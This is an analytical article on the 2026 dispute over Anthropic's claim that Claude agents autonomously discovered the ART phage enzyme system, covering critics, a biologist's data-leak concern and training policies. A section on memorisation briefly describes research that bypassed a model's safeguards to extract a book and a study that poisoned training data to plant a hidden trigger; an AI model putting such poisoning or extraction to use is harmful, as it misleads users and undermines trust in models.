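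Another worry predates Mestre's complaint. Two sources told Reuters that pharmaceutical customers might fear Anthropic would benefit from their research data, even though it promises to keep that data separate. Kauderer-Abrams acknowledged the concern and gave it as one reason the company was staying out of clinical trials.

### The announcement of 23 September

Anthropic introduced the research group and presented ART, which it called an early result, in one blog post. The post opened with three examples of discoveries that "started with a scientist noticing something odd": restriction enzymes, Taq polymerase and CRISPR. Restriction enzymes, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of invading viruses, let researchers splice genes and launched the biotechnology industry. Taq polymerase, from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, became the basis of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA.

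The examples encourage readers to see ART as the first step towards something similar, but only CRISPR started as ART has, with a pattern whose function nobody knew. In the other two cases, biologists knew early on what they had. They had watched bacteria resist phages for years before they isolated the restriction enzymes responsible, and the people who purified Taq polymerase were looking for an enzyme that copies DNA. All three examples are also famous successes, so they don't show how often an odd pattern in DNA leads to something useful.

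### What each wording commits Anthropic to

Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described Claude's part in several ways, which differ a lot in strength:

- "Autonomously discovered", from the blog post, is the strongest. It commits Anthropic to the view that Claude made the discovery without a person's help at any step that mattered.
- "With only high-level direction from our scientists", also from the post, allows people to have set the goal. It would be false if somebody had pointed the agents towards jumbo phages or repeats.
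- "Appears to be the first to notice" is about everyone else, including people who had not published. It would be just as true or false if a person at Anthropic had found the array, and "appears" leaves room for a correction.
- "Claude-led", from Amodei's posts, commits the company to very little, because a project can have one leader and many other contributors.
- "Mostly, though not entirely, by Claude", also from Amodei, admits that people did some of the work, but it is hard to check without knowing what he was measuring. Claude's share of the ideas could be very different from its share of the hours.

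Whether "autonomously discovered" is accurate depends on what counts as the discovery. If the discovery was noticing the repeats and checking them against known systems, the wording is fair, since by Anthropic's account an agent did this during an unattended run. If it also includes showing that the array produces a set of distinct RNAs, the wording is wrong, because people ran those laboratory tests. Amodei's phrases avoid this problem by giving people some of the credit.

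The blog post is also a little inconsistent. A few lines before using the word "autonomously", Anthropic says it hopes to establish a way of working in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". That describes the research group's aim, not how Claude found ART, but it fits Amodei's wording better than it fits "autonomously".

Journalists mostly repeated the claims about independence. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) kept Amodei's phrase in quotation marks. In Smithsonian magazine, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", but noted that it was unclear what use, if any, the system has. Bassi's judgement is about AI and doesn't settle how important the system is to biology. Readers could easily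 miss that distinction when a headline mentions CRISPR.

### How biologists received it

Anthropic had asked Feng Zhang to review the preprint, and he judged it favourably. Constantin included a comment from Zhang in a story on the day of the announcement. Few people are better qualified to assess the work, because Zhang's group had found TIGR-Tas through a similar search and he had co-authored Mestre's 2022 survey of bacterial RTs. His opinion is good evidence that ART is worth studying, but it doesn't replace peer review, in which a journal chooses the reviewers, or the experiments that the team had not yet done.

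By the next day, several other researchers had called the announcement premature, according to Lesage (2026) in *Claude dit avoir trouvé un système enzymatique inconnu dans l'ADN de bactériophages*.

The criticism that spread furthest came from the biologist Lucas Harrington, who posts on X as CRISPR_LuCas. He argued in a post that spotting an odd group of genes beside some repeats is usually easy, and that a real discovery means working out what the system does. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article by James O'Donnell in MIT Technology Review, reports that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly later endorsed the post.

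Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

1. To discover a molecular system, you have to find out what it does.
2. Anthropic doesn't know what ART does.
3. So Anthropic has a lead worth following up, and has not yet made a discovery.

The objection does not depend on Claude being an AI, because a team of people with the same evidence would also have only a lead. Duede and Friedman's *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* addresses the separate question of whether an AI can be a discoverer.

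Nobody disputes the second premise, so the argument depends on the first. There, "what it does" can mean the system's role, such as protecting a bacterium from phages, or its mechanism, the chemical steps by which it does so. If discovery required knowing the mechanism, nobody would have discovered DRT1, DRT5 or DRT8 yet, although biologists already know that all three stop phages. Few biologists would accept that, so the premise is more plausible if it is about the role, but ART does not meet the requirement on either reading.

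Harrington's point about difficulty doesn't depend on the first premise. Even if finding a new cluster counts as a discovery, it may be a minor one, because there are so many clusters to find. Mestre and colleagues sorted RTs into 42 groups in their 2022 survey and tested only some of them in the laboratory, and Anthropic's agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes in less than a day. With so many candidates, each one matters less and experiments become the limiting step, so the objection gets stronger the better Anthropic's method works.

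O'Donnell was more generous about the search. According to *Media Monitor*, he called narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring legitimate scientific work, and thought it notable that a general-purpose chatbot could do this. However, the narrowing did not produce ART, which an agent found during a side investigation. "Easy" may also be the wrong word for that step, since no one had published the array even though the sequences were already in the databases. But the step could have been easy and still have needed someone to look.

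Harrington also proposed that AI companies set the bar high now, so that everyone appreciates the achievement when an AI does discover a fundamentally new biological mechanism. This is sensible advice about publicity. If companies announce every new gene cluster as a discovery, people will have stopped listening by the time a bigger result arrives. But that standard is too strict as a definition of discovery, because biologists don't hold one another to it.

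O'Donnell compared the reaction to the one OpenAI received after announcing earlier in September that its agents had solved a million-dollar mathematics problem. A Scientific American article then asked whether that result was the one mathematicians cared about most, but did not argue that the solution was wrong. A proof is complete once people have checked it, so critics could only question its importance. Critics of ART can also point out that the work is unfinished.

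### Anthropic's defence and the CRISPR precedent

The first of two replies to the objection is that Anthropic never hid that it did not yet understand the system's role. It said so in the announcement, and Constantin reported this on the first day. That is a good answer to anyone who accuses the company of inventing a function for ART, but it doesn't answer Harrington, because Anthropic's admission concedes the second premise.

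The complaint about emphasis also remains. Anthropic put "CRISPR-like repeats" in the title and mentioned the missing function further down. O'Donnell points out in MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* that the comparison with CRISPR makes it sound as though the agents had found something truly remarkable. ART resembles CRISPR mostly in layout. CRISPR is famous for what biologists later learned about it and what engineers did with it, and ART has no equivalent of either.

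The other reply disputes the first premise. Biologists now treat Ishino's sighting of the repeats in 1987 as part of the discovery of CRISPR, although nobody at the time knew what they were for. By the same standard, a first sighting should count here. This is a good counterexample to the claim that a discovery always requires a known function. People can discover that something exists before anyone discovers what it does, and different people often make the two discoveries.

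But the precedent gives Anthropic only limited help. Historians of CRISPR mention Ishino because the repeats turned out to matter. If they had been leftover DNA, the observation would be a forgotten detail in a paper about a neighbouring gene. So the precedent supports giving credit for a first sighting once its importance is clear, which took 18 years for CRISPR, counting from 1987 to the first evidence linking it to immunity. It doesn't support announcing the importance in advance, because Ishino's group reported the repeats simply as an oddity.

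The word "system" may be a bigger problem than "discovered". The evidence that a certain RT, partner gene and array occur together in jumbo phages is fairly good, but calling them an enzyme system assumes they work together, which nobody has shown yet. In Anthropic's defence, biologists use the word loosely, and Mestre and colleagues also sorted RTs and their neighbours into "systems" before anyone had tested most of them.

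### ART and the four stages

In MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell describes three steps to a breakthrough. A scientist finds a strange sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme, works out what the enzyme does, then gets it to do something useful. Like Harrington, he leaves out a stage that CRISPR research went through between the first two steps, when researchers showed that the pattern was a real and conserved system. Much of the evidence for ART belongs to that stage, so the objection undervalues it.

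The table compares ART with three earlier cases, each at the date given.

| | Pattern noticed | Shown to be real and conserved | Function | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISPR, 2002 | Yes | Yes, in many microbes, with *cas* genes beside the arrays | Unknown | None |
| UG/Abi RTs, 2022 | Yes | Yes, 42 groups | Newly tested groups: four protected bacteria from phages | None |
| TIGR-Tas, February 2025 | Yes | Yes, more than 20,000 Tas proteins | Some cut DNA that matches an RNA guide; role in the phage unclear | Cut chosen sites in human cells |
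| ART, September 2026 | Yes | Mostly: a family of RTs with arrays of 3 to 21 units, which produce RNA | Unknown | None |

Research on ART is roughly where research on CRISPR was in 2002, 15 years after Ishino's paper. Anthropic made a good deal of progress in a few months, although modern databases and the example of CRISPR made this much easier. The evidence for ART in September 2026 went beyond the "weird cluster" in Harrington's post.

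The two recent cases are less flattering to Anthropic, because in both, people using ordinary methods had at least one result about function before they published, and Anthropic had none. Researchers can release a preprint before they have such a result, and doing so lets other laboratories start work sooner. Presenting that preprint alongside PCR and gene editing is harder to justify.

Anthropic can fairly say that Claude discovered a pattern, provided nobody else had found it first. Harrington is right that the more valuable work has yet to be done. If the company had shown what ART does, it would have had a new finding even if another team had seen the repeats years earlier. Because it had not, nearly all the credit depended on having noticed the repeats first.

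## Mestre's accusation and Anthropic's response, September to October 2026

On 27 September, four days after the announcement, Mestre publicly challenged Anthropic's claim to have noticed the repeats first, in a New York Times article by the science writer Carl Zimmer. Over the next two weeks he also spoke to other news organisations, and became firmer in saying that he and Claude had found the same thing but more cautious about how Claude might have found it.

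### The New York Times article of 27 September

Scientists who had already criticised the announcement mostly argued that Anthropic was calling a lead a discovery. Mestre instead said that his own team already had the finding. According to a photo caption in the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of Zimmer's article, Mestre said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Claude's new finding matched the team's work.

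The worry about a leak only makes sense if the team had already noticed the repeats when it was using Claude and put that finding into Claude. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The team could have known about the repeats for a year without any of its notes reaching Anthropic. Claude would then have found independently what the team had found privately, which happens often in science.

Reports of what the team shared became more specific as more outlets covered the story:

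- The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and shared unpublished information with Claude, according to the Times as Bot Mutiny retells it.
- It had done so for the past three years, and had given Anthropic important findings about the enzymes, according to Anadolu Ajansı, also retelling the Times.
- Mestre shared "los datos" (the data) with Anthropic's tool, according to Martínez Ron in elDiario.es.
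- He kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account, according to CNN as Recul retells it.

Drafts matter more here than code because a draft chapter on the enzymes would probably describe the array, if the team had noticed it by then, while a script that counts the genes beside an RT may reveal nothing about it. But none of these accounts includes the date of a particular conversation or file, or an explicit statement that the repeats appeared in a draft. Three years of use would go back to about autumn 2023, covering most of the time since Mestre came across the enzymes and all of the last year, when by his account the team knew about the repeats.

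Mestre presented the leak as a worry, not something he had established. He told the Times his concern was that "this information was used to train future versions of the models." In Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish version, he adds that he thinks it is important to raise the possibility. Neither Anadolu Ajansı nor Bot Mutiny quotes any of his colleagues or the University of Copenhagen, so everything in their accounts about the team's work and its use of Claude comes from him.

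### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic replied with a short statement, which news organisations were quoting by 28 September. It made three points:

1. Published work. The company was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system".
2. Training. Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", meaning the stored records of what users and Claude write to each other.
3. Access. Anthropic's molecular biology team cannot see those records.

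Mestre does not dispute the point about published work, since he says himself that his team had not published.

Anthropic's points about training and access answer two different suspicions. In the Times, Mestre worried about training, which would have changed the model itself. According to the summary of O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor*, he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which sounds more like people reading them. A model can learn a fact in training without any employee knowing, and an employee who had read about the repeats could steer a search towards them even if no model was trained on the conversations. Anthropic denied both, but it is less clear whether its wording covers every route the data could have taken.

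The translations differ slightly on training. In Anadolu Ajansı's version, Anthropic did not train Claude on users' "input", which is arguably broader than "transcripts" because it more obviously includes uploaded files. The English wording is safer to rely on because it appears to be the company's own.

If Anthropic's biologists can't see users' conversations, they can't have compared Mestre's drafts with ART before the company replied. In the statement as quoted, Anthropic doesn't say that anyone else at the company made the comparison. It also neither confirms nor denies that Mestre shared what he says he shared.

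Mestre and Anthropic both accepted that the RT was already known and that Mestre's team had published nothing on the system. They disagreed about whether anything he gave Claude had influenced the search, and neither had produced documents that would let an outsider decide. On 3 October, Bot Mutiny wrote that Mestre had raised a question, that Anthropic had denied training on transcripts, and that none of its own sources offered evidence to resolve the matter.

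The Indian news site ThePrint also carried Anthropic's response. Its story quoted Amodei as writing that ART's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear, according to Bot Mutiny. The quote suggests that Anthropic's chief executive was less sure of ART's value than readers might have guessed from the blog post's opening comparisons, though it doesn't bear on who found ART first.

### Mestre stops using Claude

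*Media Monitor* reports that by 28 September Mestre had decided to stop using Claude altogether, despite Anthropic's denial.

Two days later elDiario.es quoted him in its headline as saying "Dejaré Claude y recomiendo buscar alternativas" ("I will leave Claude and I recommend looking for alternatives"). He was now publicly warning other researchers who, like his team, use Claude on unpublished work, where before he had spoken only of a personal precaution.

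Martínez Ron also writes that the scientific community was in shock and calling for measures. The outside scientists in Recul's account of the CNN story sound much calmer, and mostly discuss how preliminary the result is and how much credit the agents deserve for it. Researchers close to Mestre may well have been more alarmed than the people CNN called.

Leaving Claude is sensible even for a researcher who thinks a leak unlikely, because someone with years of unpublished results could lose far more from a leak than from switching to another company's model. Mestre's decision to leave is therefore weak evidence about what happened to the material he had already shared. It does show that he took the possibility of a leak seriously enough to give up a tool his team had used regularly for three years. Pharmaceutical companies reportedly had a similar fear about their own data before anyone outside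 Anthropic had heard of ART.

### What Mestre told CNN

The most careful version of Mestre's case appeared on CNN on 8 October. According to Recul, he said that his work described the same viral signatures as Anthropic's, and he rejected the idea that the two groups had merely studied similar proteins. "It is essentially the same finding," he said. He did not claim that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on far more existing knowledge and human guidance than Anthropic suggested by calling the discovery autonomous.

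The table sets this beside the earlier reports.

| Date | Outlet | On having found it first | On how Claude found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September | New York Times, via Bot Mutiny | Had studied the enzymes for four years and known of the repeats for more than one | Concerned that shared information had trained later models |
| 28 September | MIT Technology Review, via *Media Monitor* | His team had already discovered the pattern | Wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations |
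| 30 September | elDiario.es, by Martínez Ron | Described the system in 2022 | Suspects that AI has stolen his ideas, in the headline's words |
| 8 October | CNN, via Recul | "Essentially the same finding" | Does not allege deliberate taking and cannot demonstrate it; thinks prior knowledge and human direction more plausible |

Some of the change may come from how reporters summarized Mestre. The entries for 28 and 30 September are in journalists' words, and he may have told Zimmer too that he had no proof. He also did not withdraw his concern about training. He said that nobody took his work deliberately, which does not rule out a model having learned from it by accident, and he said only that another explanation was more likely.

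Under the explanation Mestre preferred in October, agents could have found ART without his conversations, either because biologists who knew the field well had set up the search or because the model had learned from published surveys such as his own. If that is what happened, he would no longer have a complaint about privacy, but he could still object that Anthropic exaggerated how independently Claude worked and that his team found the system earlier.

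Anthropic's documents partly support him. According to the blog post, the scientists' "involvement was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work." In the preprint, however, the authors say they "directed the analysis" after the unattended search, as Bot Mutiny points out. Directing the analysis goes beyond the prompt and the lab work, so the blog post understates what people did in the project as a whole.

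Human direction of the later analysis doesn't fully support Mestre's accusation. An agent had already reported the repeats by then, so that direction can't explain how it noticed them. Any direction that helped it do so would have to be in the initial prompt, the software around the agents or the model's training in biology. Anthropic says the prompt was broad, and Mestre has not said what he thinks the company left out.

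Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, one of the outside scientists CNN interviewed, said that AI systems do "grunt work" very well if experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Another, Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, however, thought the shift was real because an agent had taken a broad direction and then judged for itself what mattered in the data. Finkelstein's point is fair, but it shows only that the authors could have steered the search.

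Anthropic did not answer CNN's emailed request for comment. One unanswered email means little, particularly as the company had already denied training on users' conversations. But its September statement was about data and published work and did not mention human direction, so when CNN's story ran, the company's only answer to Mestre's new explanation was in its announcement, written before he raised it.

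### Headlines about stolen work

Several headlines went further than Mestre. The elDiario.es headline says he suspects AI "le ha robado sus ideas" (has stolen his ideas). The web address of ThePrint's article presents the story as a question of whether Claude discovered an enzyme or "stole" a biologist's work. The Turkish newspaper Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) refers in its headline to a "stolen scientific discovery" and describes Mestre as openly defying Anthropic.

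Each of these is hedged with "suspects", a question or quotation marks. But "stolen" suggests that somebody took the work knowing it was Mestre's, and he doesn't say this in any of his quoted remarks. Sabah's headline appeared on 16 October, eight days after CNN reported that he was not alleging this.

The summary in Sabah also calls the affair a crisis of copyright ("telif") and ethics. Copyright protects the wording of a draft or a piece of code but not a fact about a phage's DNA, so a company would not infringe it merely by reporting the same array in its own words. In the interviews, Mestre talks about training and who found the system first.

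Other headlines were closer to what Mestre said. Sabah credits its article to Anadolu Ajansı, whose own headline on 28 September said the biologist suspected he had trained the AI. The Irish Times asked whether the AI had really made the discovery on its own, and Mestre was asking a similar question by October. Hunt's headline of 8 October mentions only a controversy.

The elDiario.es headline does quote Mestre, and he clearly has some suspicion, since he advises others to find alternatives to Claude. But the word "stolen" ties his two claims together, so if nobody ever proves a theft, readers may conclude that he was wrong about everything. His claim to have seen the repeats earlier would be just as strong if Anthropic had never had access to anything he wrote.

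### The bioRxiv version and changes to Anthropic's page

On 11 October, three days after the CNN story, Anthropic's preprint appeared on bioRxiv, a public server where biologists post papers before peer review. The company had released the first version on its own website on 23 September. Papers on bioRxiv receive only basic screening, but the server gives them a lasting public date and keeps every version, so readers can see later changes.

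The paper's bioRxiv identifier contains the date 5 October, which is normally the submission date. That is eight days after the Times article, so the team had time to respond to Mestre in the text. Biologists commonly mention another group's unpublished observation as a "personal communication", with that group's permission, or thank the group in the acknowledgements. Either would have recognized that another group said it had seen the system too, without conceding that Claude had used Mestre's data.

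Recul gives the same number of protein clusters for the bioRxiv version as Constantin gave for the first version. Recul does not report any change to the discussion of earlier work or to the acknowledgements, but its article was not a comparison of the two texts. A change there would matter more than a change to the figures. Adding a reference to earlier sightings of the array would qualify the claim that Claude "appears to be the first to notice" it. If the authors left the passage unchanged, they may have thought, as many journals would, that a paper could not cite a statement to a newspaper that was not yet supported by data.

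The posting also left the two sides in unequal positions. Anthropic's evidence was now on a permanent public record, while Mestre's was still private.

Anthropic also edited its web page about the discovery, but the edits whose content is clear have little to do with Mestre. A copy from 23 September has the full title, "Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats", in the browser tab and the link preview. By 24 September Anthropic had dropped "with CRISPR-like repeats" from both and replaced a general description of the company with a sentence saying that the system's function was still unknown.

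Ordinary tidying explains these edits. The company description looks like a default that nobody had replaced, and someone corrected "hotspring" to "hot spring" at about the same time. Although critics were already calling the announcement premature, the page's headline kept the comparison with CRISPR, so the edits don't look like a retreat from it. They also came three days before the Times article, so they can't have been a response to Mestre.

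The page's date stamp changed again on 7 October, ten days after that article. The headline and opening were the same as on 24 September. Anthropic had kept the phrase "only high-level direction", although Mestre and others had questioned this description of Claude's independence.

The latest date stamp, from 28 October, is weak evidence that the page was rewritten. The stamp on 7 October had also changed, although the opening was still the same, and a redesign of the whole website could put a new date on every page.

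## Whether Mestre's unpublished data could have reached the search

If Mestre's team did know about the array first, there are five ways Claude could have come to report the same thing:

- Anthropic trained the model on his chats.
- Someone at Anthropic read the chats and passed on what was in them.
- The agents came across public traces of the system while searching the literature.
- The biologists who set up the search steered it with knowledge that people in their field share.
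- The agents found the array in public sequence data, with no help from anyone who had seen it before.

Only training and staff access would involve his private data. Several of the explanations could be true at once. For example, experts might have pointed the agents towards a promising kind of enzyme, and the agents might then have found the array unaided.

### Training: what Anthropic's terms allow

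A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts its training text well. If that text included chats about repeats beside jumbo-phage RTs, the model could come to associate the two without storing Mestre's sentences. A slight tendency to favor such loci could be enough to make an agent examine one.

Whether Anthropic was allowed to train on Mestre's chats depends on the account he used. Before autumn 2025, the company didn't train on consumer chats unless the user had sent feedback on them or its safety systems had flagged them. On 28 August 2025, it announced new terms for chats and Claude Code sessions on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until 28 September, later extended to 8 October, to choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats. The switch allowing training was on by default, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without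 turning it off agreed.

| Account | Does Anthropic train on the chats? | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro or Max, setting on | Yes, on new and resumed chats and coding sessions | Up to five years |
| Free, Pro or Max, setting off | No, except for chats with feedback or a safety flag | 30 days after the user deletes a chat, with longer periods for the exceptions |
| Team, Enterprise, education and government plans, and the API (direct access for software) | No, unless the customer opts in | Set by the contract |

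Users can turn the setting off later, which keeps their chats out of future training runs but can't remove anything from a model that Anthropic has already trained. Anthropic also said it would automatically filter or obscure sensitive data. Such a filter presumably targets details like names and account numbers, and would be unlikely to remove a description of repeats in a phage.

Some business customers have much stronger protection. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that keeps data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on the company's Fable 5 and 5.1 models. A doctoral student on a personal plan has nothing comparable, even though their unpublished results may be just as valuable to a competitor.

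Recul describes Mestre's account as private, which suggests a personal plan but could mean only that nobody else had the password. His colleagues may have used other kinds of account, and a plan bought by their university would normally fall under the commercial terms.

### His chats and Mythos 5's training cutoff

If the team had used Claude since about autumn 2023, Anthropic's terms would have kept roughly the first two years of its chats out of training, with some exceptions. But an old chat became eligible for training if the user resumed it under the new terms. Someone who kept one long conversation going for each project could easily have made old material eligible this way.

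A model can't learn from anything written after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Anthropic didn't give a cutoff for Mythos 5 in its answer to Mestre. The company released the model in June 2026, so the released version can't have learned from later chats. Mestre therefore had a little over nine months, from the end of August 2025 to early June 2026, to write chats that were both eligible and early enough. The period was probably shorter, because developers usually stop collecting most of their data some months before a release. If the cutoff was the end of January 2026, for instance, he had about five months.

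The dates do not rule out training. Mestre says his team knew about the repeats by late September 2025, and he was still working on his doctorate in December, so he may well have been drafting his dissertation during the months that matter most. If he used Claude on a personal plan to draft it and left the training setting on, the terms allowed Anthropic to train on the material he is worried about. No published account reports whether the setting was on.

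### How well models remember rare facts

Permission to use a draft doesn't mean the model would retain it. A few chapters are a tiny part of a training set with trillions of words, and recent research gives reasons both to doubt and to suspect that a model would retain so little text.

Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. Once the training data exceeded the models' capacity, they stored less about individual examples and relied more on patterns that many examples share. The largest models train on far more text than they could store, so they are unlikely to precisely recall a fact that only one research team mentions.

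Models can memorise long texts. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. This result doesn't transfer well to a dissertation draft, because the novel is all over the internet, in full copies and in quotations, while a draft has few copies and nobody quotes it.

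Two other studies found that a small number of documents can affect a model's behaviour. In 2025, Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted documents in training data to teach models a hidden behaviour. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on far more ordinary text. So a larger training set doesn't necessarily prevent a small number of documents from having an effect. Souly's documents were unusually easy to learn from, though, because they all taught the model to produce gibberish after the same rare phrase. Mestre's word "jumbotrons" might work as such a phrase, but only if an agent came across it during the search.

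The other is *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), in which Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models on short passages containing strange facts. Training on a passage as few as three times could make a model more likely to produce a word from it in unrelated contexts. This is close to the subtle version of Mestre's worry, in which the model has a slight leaning but no record of its source. However, the team added the passages to existing models, where each one probably had more effect than it would among trillions of words.

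The studies make it unlikely that Mythos 5 could reproduce Mestre's findings from a few mentions in its training data. A weaker influence on the model is harder to rule out, especially if the team discussed the repeats in dozens of chats or if Anthropic used the chats late in training, when datasets are smaller.

If the model had learned about the repeats from Mestre's chats, it should be able to output something about them before it is given the DNA. Mythos 5 might mention an array or a partner gene more often than a model never trained on his data when both are asked about RTs in jumbo phages with web access turned off. No published account of the dispute describes such a test. The public evidence is a fragment of a session in which, Recul reports, an agent called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular". This reads like a first encounter, but a model that retained only a little from the chats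 would probably write the same thing.

### What "not trained on any user transcripts" covers

Anthropic's denial is strong evidence that it did not train on Mestre's data. The denial is unqualified, and a company about to sell shares would take a large risk by giving a newspaper a false statement about customer data.

The wording is still puzzling, because in 2025 Anthropic had asked millions of people for permission to train on their chats. One would expect at least some Claude models to have made use of it. There are several ways to read the statement:

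- "Claude" means Mythos 5, the model that ran the search, and Anthropic left user chats out of that model's training.
- "Claude" means every Claude model, and a year after asking for permission Anthropic had not yet used it.
- "Transcripts" means the raw records, and Anthropic did train on something made from them, such as users' ratings, summaries or artificial conversations modelled on real ones.

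The first two readings would rule out training on his chats as an explanation. The third would leave it slightly possible, although a finding about phage DNA would probably be lost in a rating or a summary. It is also unclear whether "transcripts" includes uploaded drafts.

Probably nobody chose the word with these distinctions in mind. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating that it trained no part of Mythos 5 on inputs, outputs, files or feedback from user accounts, or on anything derived from them.

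### Staff reading his chats

In this explanation, an employee read about the repeats in Mestre's chats and the information reached the people who wrote the prompt.

Under Anthropic's policy, employees can't open a user's conversations unless the user shares them by sending feedback or staff need to review them to enforce the usage rules. The second exception could well apply to a virologist, because safety systems that screen for dangerous biology may flag harmless work on phages. For the data to reach the search this way, a reviewer would also have had to recognize the scientific value of an obscure repeat array and mention it to the biologists.

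The company also studies how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside researchers designed studies of real conversations and Anthropic's staff collected the data with a tool that reports only aggregate results. A tool like this might show that many biologists ask Claude for help with genome analysis, but it shouldn't reveal what one team found next to one gene.

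Anthropic's denial about access applies to its "molecular biology team", but it is unclear who belongs to that team. A single team at Anthropic does laboratory work and trains Claude in biology. People who prepare training data may need access to records that laboratory biologists don't. The preprint's authors also include Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who runs life sciences, and it is unclear whether the denial covers them.

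Even so, this is the least plausible of the five explanations. Someone with a stolen tip would probably have told the agents to look at jumbo phages, or just looked up the locus. Anthropic says the team instead gave the agents a broad brief and that one of them came across ART during a side investigation. If that account is false, several people must have kept up a deception that the company's own access logs could expose.

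### Public traces and the literature search

The agents could search the scientific literature, so they could have read about ART's parts before seeing them. If they did, the session records should show that a search returned a result mentioning the array or pointing to the locus before the agent noticed the repeats.

According to 张, the agent searched the literature only after it had seen the repeats, so the search can't explain how it noticed them.

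That order applies to one agent, though, and there were 949 sessions. Agents could open tasks for one another, so an earlier session might have read something and passed on a suggestion. Tracing this would require the records of the sessions that led up to the find.

There was also little published about the repeats, since neither side has pointed to a publication that describes them. The closest material was the earlier studies of the RT, the survey by Mestre and colleagues, and reports on TIGR-Tas such as the McGovern Institute's.

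A model trained on all this would have good reason to flag an array next to an odd enzyme in a phage. Claude probably was trained on it, since published papers are standard training material. So Claude very likely drew on Mestre's work as any biologist in the field does, by learning from his published surveys. That isn't his complaint, but it means that "independent" can't mean entirely independent of him.

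A member of the team might also have described the repeats in a conference abstract or database note, or shared a Claude chat through a public link that a search engine then indexed. No report of the dispute mentions anything like this.

### Steering by experts

Mestre came to prefer this kind of explanation. People who know RTs well can influence a search without mentioning an array, by choosing the enzyme family, writing the brief, deciding which tools the agents have, and telling the agents what makes a candidate interesting.

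Ilya Finkelstein remarked that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and their earlier work strengthens his point. Matthew Durrant and Nicholas Perry, the two corresponding authors, were also the first two authors on *Bridge RNAs direct programmable recombination of target and donor DNA*, a 2024 paper from the Arc Institute, and Januka Athukoralage was a co-author. They studied IS110 elements, small pieces of mobile DNA that each carry the gene for a DNA-rearranging enzyme. They found that the non-coding DNA at the end of the element encodes an RNA that specifies which pieces of DNA the enzyme joins. Zhang's group later used the IS110 protein in its search for TIGR-Tas.

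Three of the authors were already known for finding a guide RNA in non-coding DNA beside an enzyme gene, which is almost exactly what one would hope an ART array turns out to be.

Peter Yoon, the preprint's first author, came from Jennifer Doudna's laboratory, where he led a study of CRISPR enzymes called Cas13. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, the study combined AI-predicted protein structures with older software to find previously unknown Cas13 enzymes. Yoon, Athukoralage, Perry and Durrant are presumably the four people Finkelstein had in mind.

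The team didn't need Mestre's notes to know that the DNA next to an RT is worth examining. Yoon and colleagues begin their preprint by noting that many discoveries started when a researcher noticed something atypical in sequences. It would be natural for them to tell the agents to look at raw sequence and follow up anything strange. Such an instruction would have made finding ART much more likely without revealing anything about it.

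The experts may also have influenced the search before it began, because the same team trains Claude in biology. If they wrote exercises that rewarded the model for examining non-coding DNA, it would have learned their habits without the prompt mentioning them. The brief could then be as broad as Anthropic says, and "only high-level direction" would be true of the search but would leave out much of the expertise behind it.

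If Seth Shipman was right that "many of us" knew about these systems, one of the authors might have heard about the repeats from a colleague or at a conference. Mestre's own findings could have reached Anthropic the same way, without involving his Claude account. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is a more ordinary route than training or staff access.

If experts steered the agents towards ART specifically, the prompt or the supporting instructions should mention phages, arrays or non-coding DNA. The prompt, as Zhang paraphrases it, was about as general as it could be. The supporting instructions matter just as much, but the news reports don't quote them. I expect the experts did some general steering, since people who design a search can hardly avoid it, but the case for specific steering is much weaker.

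### Independent rediscovery

The sequences containing the array were in public databases, so seeing it did not require private data. Anyone who read the locus past the end of the RT gene had a fair chance of noticing that the sequence repeats.

If this is what happened, other people should have found the array in the same way. Mestre says his team noticed the repeats without any help from Anthropic's agents, and Shipman's remark may mean that other laboratories had noticed them too. The more researchers had already seen the array, the easier it must be to see, and the less reason there is to think that Claude needed a leak. Evidence that Mestre was first therefore doesn't show that Anthropic used his data, and if anything it slightly suggests that Anthropic didn't.

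The sequences had been available for years, but very few people seem to have noticed anything because few were looking. The agents ran 949 sessions with instructions to find unusual RTs, probably giving the DNA around these genes more attention than anyone had ever given it in a single day.

The public evidence, most of which comes from Anthropic, best fits independent rediscovery with some general guidance from experts. This explanation doesn't require a policy breach or exceptional recall, and it matches the reported order of events.

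### What the session transcripts can show

Yoon and colleagues claim that Claude identified ART by examining the DNA directly. They rely on the session transcripts, which record what the agents read and wrote and are separate from the user transcripts in Anthropic's denial. The session transcripts are good evidence of how the agent recognised the repeats, because the array was in the text it was reading and a model that can spot repetition "by eye" doesn't need a hint to do so.

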